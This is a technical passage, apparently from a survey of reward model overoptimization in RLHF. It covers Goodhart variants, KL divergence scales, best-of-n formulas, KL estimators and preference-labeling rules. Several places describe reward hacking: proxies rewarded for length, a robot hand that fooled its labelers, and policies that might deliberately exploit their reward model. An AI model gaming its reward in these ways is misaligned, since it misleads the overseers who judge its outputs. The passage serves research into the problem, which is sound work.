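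*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimization leads to unusual cases where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions. In the first, the learned relationship was a simplification that worked only in the observed range, such as a straight line fitted to a short piece of a curve. In the second, the relationship itself changes beyond some point, as when the wind is too strong for the instrument that measures it. The earlier example of a proxy that rewards length is of the first kind.

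Gao and colleagues attributed the shortfall in $\alpha$ to regressional Goodhart and most of $\beta$ to extremal Goodhart. If the proxy score rises by 1 per unit of $d$, and the gold score follows the best-of-*n* curve with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, then at $d = 2$ the proxy score is 2.0 and the gold score is 0.8. Of the 1.2-point gap, 0.4 comes from the lower initial slope, $(1 - \alpha)d$, and 0.8 from the quadratic term, $\beta d^2$. On this reading, larger proxies have a lower $\beta$ because they score unfamiliar responses more accurately.

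*Causal Goodhart* occurs when a proxy rewards a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. If informative answers happen to be long, a proxy may learn to reward length, and optimization then adds length without adding information. The researchers expected this to look the same as regressional Goodhart in their curves. *Adversarial Goodhart* requires an agent that deliberately manipulates the proxy, which the researchers did not think their models could do.

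The least secure part of the interpretation is its assignment of different effects to the two coefficients. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader doubted that the effects would separate so neatly into the terms of a formula. An author replied that one part of regressional Goodhart can be isolated, the case of independent noise that the equation covers, but agreed that the rest was "a bit blurry". The discussion section of the 2023 version keeps the interpretation of $\alpha$ but drops the one of $\beta$.

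Later theory supports the claim that independent noise is not enough, with one exception. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers errors that are independent of true quality. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, and quality has no upper bound, weakening the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get a very high proxy score by giving slightly more probability to a few responses with extreme errors. Its KL divergence from the initial policy stays tiny, and its true quality barely changes.

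Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They concluded that the decline Gao and colleagues measured probably arose because the errors were not independent of quality. Optimizing for high error may bring out features that people, or the gold model, dislike. They could not rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors.

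Errors that average zero at every level of quality can still do harm if they are larger at some levels than at others. In an example from the same paper, the proxy makes large errors on responses of middling quality and none on the others. The highest proxy scores then go almost entirely to middling responses whose errors raised their scores, rather than to the best responses.

The true score rose and then fell with particular reward models, but this need not happen with every imperfect proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. Every score is wrong, but the ranking of responses is still correct, so optimizing the proxy does no damage. Depending on how a proxy's errors relate to quality, the true score may also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

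### Limits the authors named

According to Gao and colleagues, the experiment's main limitation is that it measures only the damage from the mismatch between the proxy and the gold labels. Real RLHF has a second mismatch, between the labels and what people actually want. In their example, taken from earlier work, a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball, and the labelers approved because the camera view misled them. A gold model trained on such labels would also score this behavior highly, so its scores would not reveal the problem.

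The OpenAI researchers also warned in 2022 that results from the synthetic setup might not carry over to human labelers, because reward models are correlated with one another. In the 2023 version of the paper, they went further and concluded that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. This directly affects the finding on proxy size, because the largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model and shared its architecture. Some of its apparent robustness may therefore come from resembling the gold model.

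All the reported experiments used the InstructGPT prompts and models. The researchers mentioned that curves from the WebGPT setting looked similar, but they published no measurements from it. They cautioned against extrapolating to more capable systems, because a policy that could work out how its reward model assigns scores, and deliberately exploit that, might break the smooth trends. They did not test repeated rounds of training with fresh labels, although they derived a prediction for that case from their reinforcement learning formula.

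In the online discussion, one reader suggested that if overfitting is a special case of Goodhart's law, then regularization, which pushes a model toward simpler solutions, should help against both. The author who replied expected it to help a lot, but said that a preference for simplicity leads to the wrong rule if the simplest rule that fits the training data is a bad one, or if the data themselves are faulty. In another exchange, about combining several reward models, the author had done few such experiments and guessed that the obvious approach, training each model on a different split or ordering of the data, would not work very well.

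## KL divergence as the measure of optimization

Plotting the gold score against KL divergence puts best-of-*n* sampling and PPO on the same axis. The value of *n* and the number of PPO updates aren't comparable, and even among PPO runs, an update moves the policy further when the learning rate is higher. In the online discussion of the 2022 paper by Gao and colleagues, a co-author said they chose KL mostly because earlier work had used it to measure how much optimization reinforcement learning had done. The co-author added that KL also limits how far a model's logits, the raw scores behind its token probabilities, can change.

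### Why the square root

Close to the initial policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. For example, if the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 shifts by $m$, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is $m^2/2$, so doubling the shift from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the KL from 0.005 to 0.02 nats. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, points out that the same rule holds approximately for any two nearby members of a smooth family of distributions. The square root of the KL therefore behaves like a distance from the initial policy. In the PPO runs of Gao and colleagues without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so its square root grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates.

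Plotting scores against the square root of KL divergence also makes the curves easier to read. The largest possible gain for normally distributed scores is proportional to $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, so a policy that made perfect use of a perfect reward model would follow a straight line. Actual proxy scores nearly follow a straight line, while gold scores bend away from it. Many plots label the axis in nats but space it by the square root, so that 1, 4, 9 and 16 nats are equally far apart.

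### The formula for best-of-*n*

Best-of-*n* sampling shifts probability from low-scoring responses to high-scoring ones. The size of this shift can be measured using each response's percentile rank by proxy score, $u$, which is the probability that a fresh draw from the initial policy for the same prompt scores no higher. If no single response is very likely, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for responses from the initial policy.

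The best of $n$ draws has a rank below $t$ only if all $n$ draws do, which happens with probability $t^n$. The density of its rank is the derivative, $n t^{n-1}$, whereas the density for a single draw is 1. Best-of-*n* therefore multiplies the probability density of a response at rank $u$ by $n u^{n-1}$. With $n = 2$, the top response becomes twice as likely, the median response stays as likely as before, and the worst responses are almost never selected.

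The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log u \, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

because the integral equals $-1/n$.

| *n* | $\log n$ | KL divergence (nats) | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 256 | 5.55 | 4.55 | 2.13 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 12,500 | 9.43 | 8.43 | 2.90 |
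| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

For large *n*, the KL divergence of best-of-*n* sampling is about $\log n - 1$, so each doubling of *n* adds only about 0.7 nats. This slow growth limits how far best-of-*n* curves extend. Coste and colleagues stopped at *n* = 12,500 because of the compute required, and one more nat would have taken about 34,000 samples per prompt.

### When the formula is too high

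Many papers treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest example is a model with two possible outputs, each with probability 1/2, one of which scores higher. Best-of-*n* returns the worse output only if all *n* draws produce it, which happens with probability $2^{-n}$. As *n* grows, the probability of the better output approaches 1, twice its original value, so the KL divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats.

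| *n* | Exact KL in the two-output example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 5.91 |

The derivation is wrong here because it gives every draw its own rank. When several draws are the same text, choosing the highest-ranked among them does not change the output, but the formula still includes that choice in the KL divergence.

Beirami and colleagues also bounded the error. Let $p$ be the probability that two independent draws for a prompt are identical. The formula is then too high by at most $2n(n-1)p$, which is four times the expected number of identical pairs among the *n* draws. Long stories sampled at a normal temperature will almost never come out the same twice, so the formula is nearly exact for them. It can be far off for short factual answers. With Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and prompts such as "What is the capital of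 France?", it was already loose at an *n* of about 20.

The ceiling depends on how likely the initial policy is to give the response with the highest proxy score. If that probability is 1%, sampling can't move the policy more than $-\log 0.01$, or 4.6 nats, even though the formula gives 10.0 nats at $n = 60{,}000$.

Beirami and colleagues propose a replacement that uses the initial policy's probability $\varepsilon$ for the response actually selected. Write $q = (1-\varepsilon)^n$ for the probability that this response does not turn up in *n* draws. The estimate is then

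$$\hat{D} = q\left[\log n - \frac{n-1}{n} + (n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)\right] + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{\varepsilon}.$$

If the selected response is rare, $q$ is close to 1 and the estimate is close to the value from the usual formula. If the response is almost certain to appear among the $n$ draws, the estimate approaches $-\log\varepsilon$. For $n = 1{,}000$, the estimate is 5.9 nats when the selected response has a probability of one in a million, and 4.6 nats when it has a probability of 1%. The estimate followed the exact KL closely in numerical examples, but it varies a lot when a rare, high-scoring response appears in some sets of draws and not in others.

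The correction can only lower the KL values, and it doesn't change the gold scores. Best-of-*n* policies therefore achieve their gains at the reported KL or less, and a peak reported at 6 nats may occur at a somewhat lower KL. The formula doesn't affect comparisons of two proxies at the same *n*, but it does affect the coefficients fitted by Gao and colleagues, which describe the gold score as a function of this KL. Aouad and colleagues still used the formula as the conventional scale in 2026, up to $n = 8{,}192$.

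### One pool of samples for every *n*

The gold score at a given *n* is an average over many possible sets of *n* responses. The WebGPT estimator takes one pool of $N$ responses per prompt, uses it for every *n*, and averages over all its subsets of size *n*. Each subset is a set of *n* independent draws, so the average is unbiased.

Nobody has to list the subsets. Sort the pool from the lowest proxy score to the highest, and let $g_i$ be the gold score of the response in position $i$. That response wins a subset if the other $n-1$ members all come from the $i-1$ responses below it. The number of such subsets is $\binom{i-1}{n-1}$, out of $\binom{N}{n}$ in total, so the estimate is

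$$\hat{R}_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, g_i.$$

Take a pool of four responses with gold scores of −0.5, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3, in order of proxy score. There are six pairs. The lowest response wins none of them, the next wins one, the third wins two and the top one wins three. The estimate for $n = 2$ is

$$\hat{R}_2 = \frac{1 \times 0.1 + 2 \times 0.9 + 3 \times 0.3}{6} \approx 0.47.$$

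The same pool gives 0.20 for $n = 1$, 0.45 for $n = 3$ and 0.30 for $n = 4$. Even with only four scored responses, the curve rises and then falls, because the response with the highest proxy score is not the best one. Replacing the $g_i$ with proxy scores gives the proxy curve.

The estimates become noisier toward the right-hand end of the curve, where overoptimization appears. The top response in the pool has a weight of $n/N$. In *llm_optimization*, the code Coste and colleagues published, the default pool has 12,600 responses per prompt and the largest $n$ is 12,500. At that $n$, the top response has 99% of the weight for each prompt, and only averaging over prompts reduces the noise. At $n = 100$, the top response has less than 1%. Neighboring points also share most of their data, so a curve can look smooth and still be wrong across many adjacent points.

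### Estimating KL after reinforcement learning

A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no such formula, and researchers have to estimate its KL divergence from responses that it generates. The estimators all start from the log-ratio

$$\ell = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x),$$

which is the sum of the log-ratios of the response's tokens. The mean of $\ell$ is an unbiased estimate of the KL. However, $\ell$ is negative for every response that the initial policy was more likely to give, so the mean of a small sample can be negative too, which the true KL never is. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces this noise by Rao–Blackwellization, a statistical technique that replaces part of a random quantity with its exact average. For language models, that means averaging over all possible next tokens instead of using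 only the token that the policy happened to choose.

Coste and colleagues avoided negative values by averaging $\tfrac{1}{2}\ell^2$, an estimator they took from Schulman's post. The post also offers an alternative that is never negative and is still unbiased:

$$k_3 = e^{-\ell} - 1 + \ell.$$

The term $e^{-\ell}$ is the initial policy's probability divided by the optimized policy's, and over samples from the optimized policy it averages 1. The part added to $\ell$ therefore averages 0. Expanding the exponential gives

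$$k_3 = \frac{\ell^2}{2} - \frac{\ell^3}{6} + \frac{\ell^4}{24} - \dots$$

The squared form is the first term of this series, and it is accurate only when the later terms are negligible. For $\ell = 0.1$ the squared form gives 0.0050 and the full series gives 0.0048, but for $\ell = 5$ they give 12.5 and 4.0.

Schulman compared the three estimators on pairs of normal distributions with true divergences of 0.005 and 0.5. The same calculation can be extended to 10 nats, a typical value in overoptimization experiments. The table shows each estimator's average error and then the standard deviation of a single sample, both divided by the true KL.

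| True KL | Mean log-ratio | Half the squared log-ratio | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0%; 20 | 0.2%; 1.4 | 0%; 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0%; 2 | 25%; 1.7 | 0%; 1.7 |
| 10 | 0%; 0.45 | 500%; 4.7 | 0%; 2,200 |

In this example, the squared form averages $K + K^2/2$ for a true divergence of $K$, so at 10 nats it gives 60. Schulman judged $k_3$ to be strictly better than the squared form at 0.5 nats, but at 10 nats a rare response that the initial policy strongly favored makes $e^{-\ell}$ enormous and the $k_3$ estimate useless. The plain log-ratio is by far the noisiest of the three at 0.005 nats but the best at 10 nats, where its average over 1,000 responses has a standard error of about 0.14 nats.

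These figures apply to whole responses. The error is usually smaller if the estimator works on one token at a time and sums the results, because the change at each token is usually small. For example, if 10 nats are spread evenly over 200 tokens, each token contributes 0.05 nats. If each token behaves like the normal example, the squared form gives 0.05125 nats per token and 10.25 in total, an error of 2.5%. If the same 10 nats are spread evenly over only 10 tokens, the total is 15.

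Current software libraries mostly estimate KL token by token. According to PyTorch's *torchrl* documentation, its version of $k_3$ returns one value per token and is unbiased only for tokens that the policy generated. The KL penalty described in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* sums the plain log-ratios over the sequence, which gives the log-ratio of the whole response.

The equation that Coste and colleagues give for PPO does not specify whether the squared log-ratio is for a whole response or a single token. The README for their code contains no formula, only a note that each evaluation records the KL divergence from the initial policy. Their PPO plots extend to a KL of 150. If they squared the log-ratios of whole responses, and these were distributed as in the normal example, a reading of 150 would correspond to a true divergence of about 16 nats. If they summed the squares over tokens,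 the true value could be close to 150. They caution that their PPO and best-of-*n* scales differ, partly because of how they calculate the KL. Their PPO runs can still be compared with one another because they all use the same estimator.

### Equal KL does not mean equal optimization

Even if KL divergence were estimated perfectly, it would be a poor scale for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-*n*, because PPO needs far more KL than best-of-*n* to raise or lower the gold score. At the same KL, a best-of-*n* policy may already be past its peak while a PPO policy is still improving. Comparing the two at a single KL could therefore make best-of-*n* look more prone to overoptimization, when it is only further through a similar rise and fall in gold score.

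Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-*n* searches close to the initial policy, so the KL divergence from that policy grows only with $\log n$. Each PPO update starts from the policy produced by the previous one, so changes accumulate whether or not they increase reward.

Best-of-*n* also uses unusually little KL for the improvement it achieves. In a toy model with three possible responses, Beirami and colleagues found that it was almost the same as the policy with the highest win rate at each KL. PPO could in principle do equally well. Aouad and colleagues computed an idealized version of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses according to their proxy scores. Its peak gold scores grew with the amount of preference data almost exactly as those of best-of-*n* did. This suggests that the extra KL in PPO runs comes from the training process, not from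 the goal of maximizing a reward near the initial policy.

A policy can also move a long way without affecting either score. Suppose the initial policy opens 1% of its answers with a certain stock phrase, and after training it opens all of them that way. That change alone adds 4.6 nats of KL divergence, even if the phrase affects neither reward model's score. Best-of-*n* with a proxy that assigned each response a fixed random score would also move the policy 5.9 nats at $n = 1{,}000$, with no expected gain in the gold score.

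Average KL can also be small when a policy's behavior has changed greatly on a few prompts. If a policy changes its behavior on only one prompt in a thousand, but on those prompts always gives a kind of answer that the initial policy gave one time in a billion, the average KL is about 0.02 nats. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend KL for comparing runs of one method, where it gave clean trends, and advise against using it to compare different methods.

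Another sampling method shows that the choice of scale can reverse a ranking. Beirami and colleagues analyze "rewind-and-repeat", which draws responses until one scores above a threshold. If a fraction $w$ of responses pass, it needs $1/w$ draws on average and has a KL of $-\log w$. Its win rate against the initial policy, judged by the reward model used for selection, is $1 - w/2$. The win rate for best-of-*n* is at most $n/(n+1)$, and is close to this bound when identical responses are rare.

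| Method | Average draws | KL (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000 | 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.90% |
| Rewind-and-repeat, same number of draws | 1,000 | 6.91 | 99.95% |
| Rewind-and-repeat, same KL | 368 | 5.91 | 99.86% |

Rewind-and-repeat is better for a fixed amount of computation, and best-of-*n* is better for a fixed KL. The differences are tiny here, but they show that "the same amount of optimization" is only defined relative to a chosen measure.

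### Other scales

Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy score as an alternative to KL divergence, since best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning both directly increase it. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning still needed a larger increase in the proxy score at first to reach the same gold score, but its gold score eventually peaked higher.

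The proxy score's unit depends on the proxy, so plots for two reward models are comparable only after calibration, and a fix for overoptimization that changes the reward also changes the axis. KL has the same meaning whichever reward model guided the optimization, so it is the more convenient axis for studies that hold the optimizer fixed and vary the proxy.

Others have proposed a different divergence. The chi-squared divergence uses the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

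$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}\right] - 1.$$

The chi-squared divergence reacts strongly to small, well-targeted changes. Moving 0.1% of the probability onto a response that had a one-in-a-billion probability adds about 0.01 nats of KL, but about 1,000 to the chi-squared divergence. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for using chi-squared because a proxy is usually chosen for its correlation with the true reward under ordinary behavior. They prove that the proxy reward minus a suitable chi-squared term gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and they also test the term as a penalty. Their version compares the situations the two policies reach as well as the actions they take. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also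 suggests replacing KL when a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed.

The chi-squared divergence limits the change in the average of any score with standard deviation $\sigma$ to $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$, even if extreme scores are fairly common. The KL limit, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, assumes that the scores are normal or similarly well behaved. For such scores, however, the chi-squared limit is very loose. Under the assumptions behind the best-of-*n* formula, best-of-1,000 has a chi-squared divergence of $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, or about 499, which allows a gain of 22 standard deviations. The KL limit is 3.44 standard deviations, and the actual gain with a perfect reward model is 3.24. KL is therefore much more informative for plotting ordinary reward scores, even if the chi-squared divergence turns out to be the safer penalty.

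### The KL penalty as early stopping

Developers commonly add a KL penalty to keep a policy near its starting point. Gao and colleagues tested whether the penalty reduces overoptimization by repeating a PPO run with several penalty coefficients, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. Runs with and without a penalty followed the same curve of gold score against KL, but each penalized run settled at some point along it. Stopping the unpenalized run at that KL would have given about the same gold score.

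The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score, so the gap between the two widened. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments for this reason.

If the penalty works like early stopping, its coefficient has to be tuned just as a stopping time does. The policy goes past the peak if the coefficient is too small and stays short of it if the coefficient is too large. Results from Coste and colleagues are consistent with this. When they trained against single reward models with noisy labels, a coefficient of 0.2 prevented overoptimization but reduced performance considerably, whereas 0.01 was enough with their more cautious reward model ensembles.

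Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, and say they had seen some evidence of this. Like a KL penalty, PPO's own limit on each update considerably slows the drift from the initial policy. In their experiments, this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why.

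## Turning gold scores into preference labels

A gold reward model scores every response, but the proxy learns from comparisons, so researchers have to convert the scores into labels. They decide which responses to pair, how to handle ties, and whether to always label the higher-scoring response as preferred. These choices affect what the proxy can learn about how far apart the gold scores are, and how much label noise (labels that contradict the order of the gold scores) is in its training data.

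### Three labeling rules

The *deterministic* rule always labels the response with the higher gold score as preferred. *Bradley–Terry sampling* does so with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores. *Random flipping* starts from the deterministic labels and reverses a fixed share of them, regardless of the gap.

The table compares a pair of responses whose gold scores differ by 0.2 with a pair whose gold scores differ by 2. For each, it gives the probability that the higher-scoring response wins and the gap in proxy scores that minimizes the average loss over many such pairs.

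| Rule | Gold gap 0.2 | Gold gap 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 1; no finite gap | 1; no finite gap |
| Bradley–Terry sampling | 0.55; 0.2 | 0.88; 2 |
| 25% random flips | 0.75; 1.1 | 0.75; 1.1 |

The pairwise loss is lowest when the proxy's predicted probability equals the actual frequency $p$ of the label, so the best proxy gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For $p = 0.75$, this is $\log 3$, or about 1.1.

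With sampled labels, a proxy can in principle recover the gold scores up to an additive constant, but it needs a lot of data. A label for the close pair is wrong 45% of the time, and it takes nearly 400 labels to reduce the 95% margin of error to 5 points, the difference between 0.55 and 0.5.

Deterministic labels order every pair correctly, even when the gold scores are close, but a gap of 0.2 gets the same label as a gap of 2. For either pair, the loss keeps falling as the proxy's two scores move further apart. In practice, the proxy scores many responses with one network and can't distinguish all of them. Responses that it represents similarly win some comparisons and lose others, which limits the gaps between its scores and provides some indirect information about which pairs have close gold scores.

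Flipping labels at random sets a finite target for the gap between two responses' proxy scores, but the target is the same whether their gold scores are close or far apart. With three or more responses, no set of proxy scores can meet that target for every pair. Suppose responses A, B and C have gold scores of 2.2, 2 and 0, and the target gap is 1.1. If the proxy puts A 1.1 points above B, and B 1.1 above C, then A is 2.2 above C, twice the target. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best compromise spaces the scores 0.76 apart. If the data contain only the pairs A–B and B–C, the spacing is 1.1. In both cases, the proxy scores are evenly spaced even though the gold scores are not.

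The example is a case of a theorem in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). If preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the best-fitting reward model depends on the distribution of responses that the pairs come from. So under the deterministic and flipping rules, the choice of pairs affects which scores the proxy learns, even with unlimited data.

### Sampling depends on the unit of the gold score

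Multiplying all gold scores by 5 doesn't change the ranking, so the deterministic labels stay the same. But the gaps of 0.2 and 2 become 1 and 10, which raises the probability that a sampled label favors the higher-scoring response to 0.73 and 0.99995, respectively.

If the gold scores of responses to the same prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, about 27% of sampled labels contradict the gold ranking. This share falls to 17% with a standard deviation of 2 and rises to 37% with a standard deviation of 0.5. Because the unit of the scores is arbitrary, researchers who sample labels should choose it deliberately.

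Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, multiply the gold gap by a constant $\beta$ before sampling labels. The labels are random at $\beta = 0$ and approach the deterministic ones as $\beta$ grows. Raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 10 lowered the error rate from 38% to 5%. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) sets the noise level first, rescaling the true reward until the average preference probability is 0.9.

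The noise level can change which method looks best. Sun and colleagues compared ordinary Bradley–Terry proxies with classifiers that predict separately for each response whether it won its comparison. The Bradley–Terry proxies did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers held up better as the error rate rose. A researcher who used the gold scores without rescaling them could have reached either conclusion.

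Sampling also needs an interpretation, because a single person rarely gives opposite answers to the same question. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) sampled labels from a reward model built on Google's Gemini Pro. They treated the labels as coming from a pool of raters with different tastes, since two labels for the same pair agreed only about 62% of the time on average. They used sampled labels only for training and evaluated policies by averaging the preference probabilities, which removes the sampling noise.

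### Deterministic labels and recalibration

Gao and colleagues tried sampling too, but it gave noisier results, so they used deterministic labels. Random label errors make preferences harder to detect. If responses with some useful feature win 60% of comparisons under clean labels, they win only 55% when a quarter of the labels are wrong at random. This halves their margin above 50%, so detecting it takes about four times as many comparisons.

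The price of deterministic labels is miscalibration. A proxy trained on them learns that the better response always wins, so its score gaps no longer correspond to the gold model's confidence. Gao and colleagues corrected for this with *soft labels*, which record the gold model's preference probability $p$ instead of a winner. On a validation set of such labels, they looked for the factor $c$ that minimizes

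$$-\mathbb{E}\big[p \log \sigma(c\hat\Delta) + (1-p)\log \sigma(-c\hat\Delta)\big],$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the proxy's score gap for a pair. They then multiplied the proxy's scores by $c$.

Recalibration multiplies all of the proxy's score gaps by the same factor, so it can correct their overall scale but not their relative sizes. If the proxy's gaps are 0.6 and 6 for the two pairs with gold gaps of 0.2 and 2, a factor of one third corrects both. If the proxy's gaps are 3 and 6, no single factor can. The best one is about 0.25, which gives predicted probabilities of 0.68 and 0.82, where the gold model gives 0.55 and 0.88. The proxy's probability is still too high for the close pair and is now too low for the clear one.

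Using soft labels also brings back the dependence on the gold score's unit, because the labels are calculated from gold score gaps. The researchers rescaled the scores after the experiments, so this affects only the height of the proxy curves in the plots.

Researchers could instead train the proxy on soft labels, which give the same expected loss as sampled labels without the randomness. But each label would then be a precise probability, which a single human comparison never provides, so the experiment would resemble ordinary RLHF less closely.

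### Random flips and human disagreement

Coste and colleagues built two versions of their dataset, one with deterministic labels and one with 25% of the labels reversed. They added the noise mainly for realism, since human labelers often disagree about a quarter of the time or more. They also explain in an appendix that they used the noisy labels in their replication of the best-of-*n* results to highlight overoptimization, which they had found difficult to observe with the amount of sampling they could do. The size of the decline in their noisy curves therefore depends partly on the noise level they chose.

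A disagreement rate of 25% also differs from a flip rate of 25%. If two labelers are each wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently, they disagree with probability $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, which is 37.5% for $\varepsilon = 0.25$. Making two simulated labelers disagree 25% of the time requires flipping only about 15% of the labels. A 25% flip rate corresponds to 62.5% agreement, near the bottom of the 60% to 75% range that Coste and colleagues cite for people. They also ran a test with 35% flips, which corresponds to 54.5% agreement, well below that range.

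The 62.5% is almost the same as the repeat agreement that Dwaracherla and colleagues measured for their sampled labels, but the errors are spread differently across pairs. In the earlier example, where gold scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of random pairs are more than 2 points apart. Those pairs account for 16% of the wrong labels under uniform flips but only 4% under Bradley–Terry sampling, so uniform flips produce many more labels that favor a clearly worse response. Sun and colleagues consider it more reasonable to assume that people make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, and cite psychological research.

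Real disagreement fits neither rule well. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Labelers favored different responses in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these cases and attributed most of them to differences in taste or to vague prompts. Differences over length contributed to 38% and 44% of the cases, while errors in the responses contributed to only 14% and 24%.

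Such disagreement is systematic. Someone who likes short answers will prefer them consistently, whereas random flips are unrelated to the responses' content. Sampling labels from a gold model's scores doesn't reproduce this pattern either. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models, even when trained on every individual label, gave similar score gaps to pairs that divided people and pairs on which they agreed. If people split evenly over a pair but the gold model scores one response 2 points higher, sampling makes that response win 88% of the time.

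Results on label noise are hard to compare because "25% noise" can mean that 25% of the labels were reversed or that 25% were replaced at random, which leaves many of them right. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% random corruption scored close to its clean baseline on two benchmarks. With 100% corruption, its accuracy on one of them was 53%, close to chance, so the corrupted labels were random replacements rather than reversals. For two-way labels, replacing 50% at random does as much damage as reversing 25%, and at 50% corruption the benchmark score had dropped from 80% to 76%. These benchmarks measure accuracy on fixed comparisons, so they don't show how the reward model would hold up under optimization.

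### Ties and the choice of pairs

Exact ties between gold scores should be rare, but they can occur, for instance when the two responses are identical or when a model rounds its scores. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, for example, scores between 2 and 4 can only be multiples of 1/64. Aouad and colleagues excluded pairs of identical responses and broke the remaining ties by coin toss. Dwaracherla and colleagues redrew the second response until it differed from the first.

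There are more options for near-ties. The proxy learns nothing from pairs that are dropped. With deterministic labels, it learns which response has the slightly higher gold score. With a label of 0.5 for each response, the loss is lowest when the proxy's two scores are equal, so the proxy learns that the gap is small.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested rules of this kind on simulated robots before gold reward models came into use for language models. Its simulated teachers compared short stretches of behavior by the true reward. One teacher sampled its labels, one reversed 10% of them, one marked near-ties as equal, and one skipped pairs in which neither behavior reached a minimum reward. Sampled and reversed labels often hurt performance considerably. On harder tasks such as walking on four legs, marking near-ties or skipping poor pairs worked better than perfect labels for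 every pair. Marking near-ties may have helped because a tie label indicates that the two rewards are close, which a forced choice does not.

Researchers still use these rules. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) combines all of them. It sets the thresholds for ties and skipped pairs as fractions of the average reward, so they don't depend on the reward's scale.

In language-model experiments, researchers usually pair two random responses to the same prompt. To test other choices, Sun and colleagues had a gold model score ten responses per prompt. In one condition they paired the two middle-ranked responses, and in another the best with the worst. They sampled the labels with $\beta = 1$ and measured the gold score after best-of-500. Proxies trained on middle-ranked pairs often failed to improve the gold score. When labels are sampled, pairs with such close scores get nearly random labels. Deterministic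 labels would have given the correct order, so the failure may be specific to sampling. Pairing the best with the worst avoids the problem, but it requires gold scores before labeling, and these aren't available when people do the labeling.

Sun and colleagues also paired responses to different prompts, which tends to produce larger gaps in gold score and therefore fewer wrong labels. Proxies trained on these pairs led to higher gold scores, especially where responses to the same prompt were very similar. The result may not carry over to human labelers, because the gold model's cross-prompt labels are correct by definition in this experiment. A model trained only on comparisons within prompts has no shared baseline for comparing scores across prompts.

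Pairs can also be chosen to cover what the proxy has not yet learned. Dwaracherla and colleagues drew 100 candidate responses per prompt and used an ensemble of ten small reward models to select two that each had some chance of being the best. This method needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the performance that random pairing reached with 30,000. Comparison counts are therefore a meaningful measure of the amount of data only when pairs are chosen the same way.

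### Gold gain and the number of comparisons

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues tested whether the peak gold score still grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels are sampled instead of deterministic, where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

The experiment used 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. For each prompt, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses, which were divided into 300 pairs. The gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and the proxies were smaller Qwen3 models, each trained for a single pass over its comparisons.

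For the noisy version, the researchers sampled one Bradley–Terry label per pair and kept it fixed. These labels differed from the deterministic ones in 33.6% of pairs. Between the two versions, the researchers changed only the labels, keeping the pairs, their order, the proxy's initial weights and the test responses the same.

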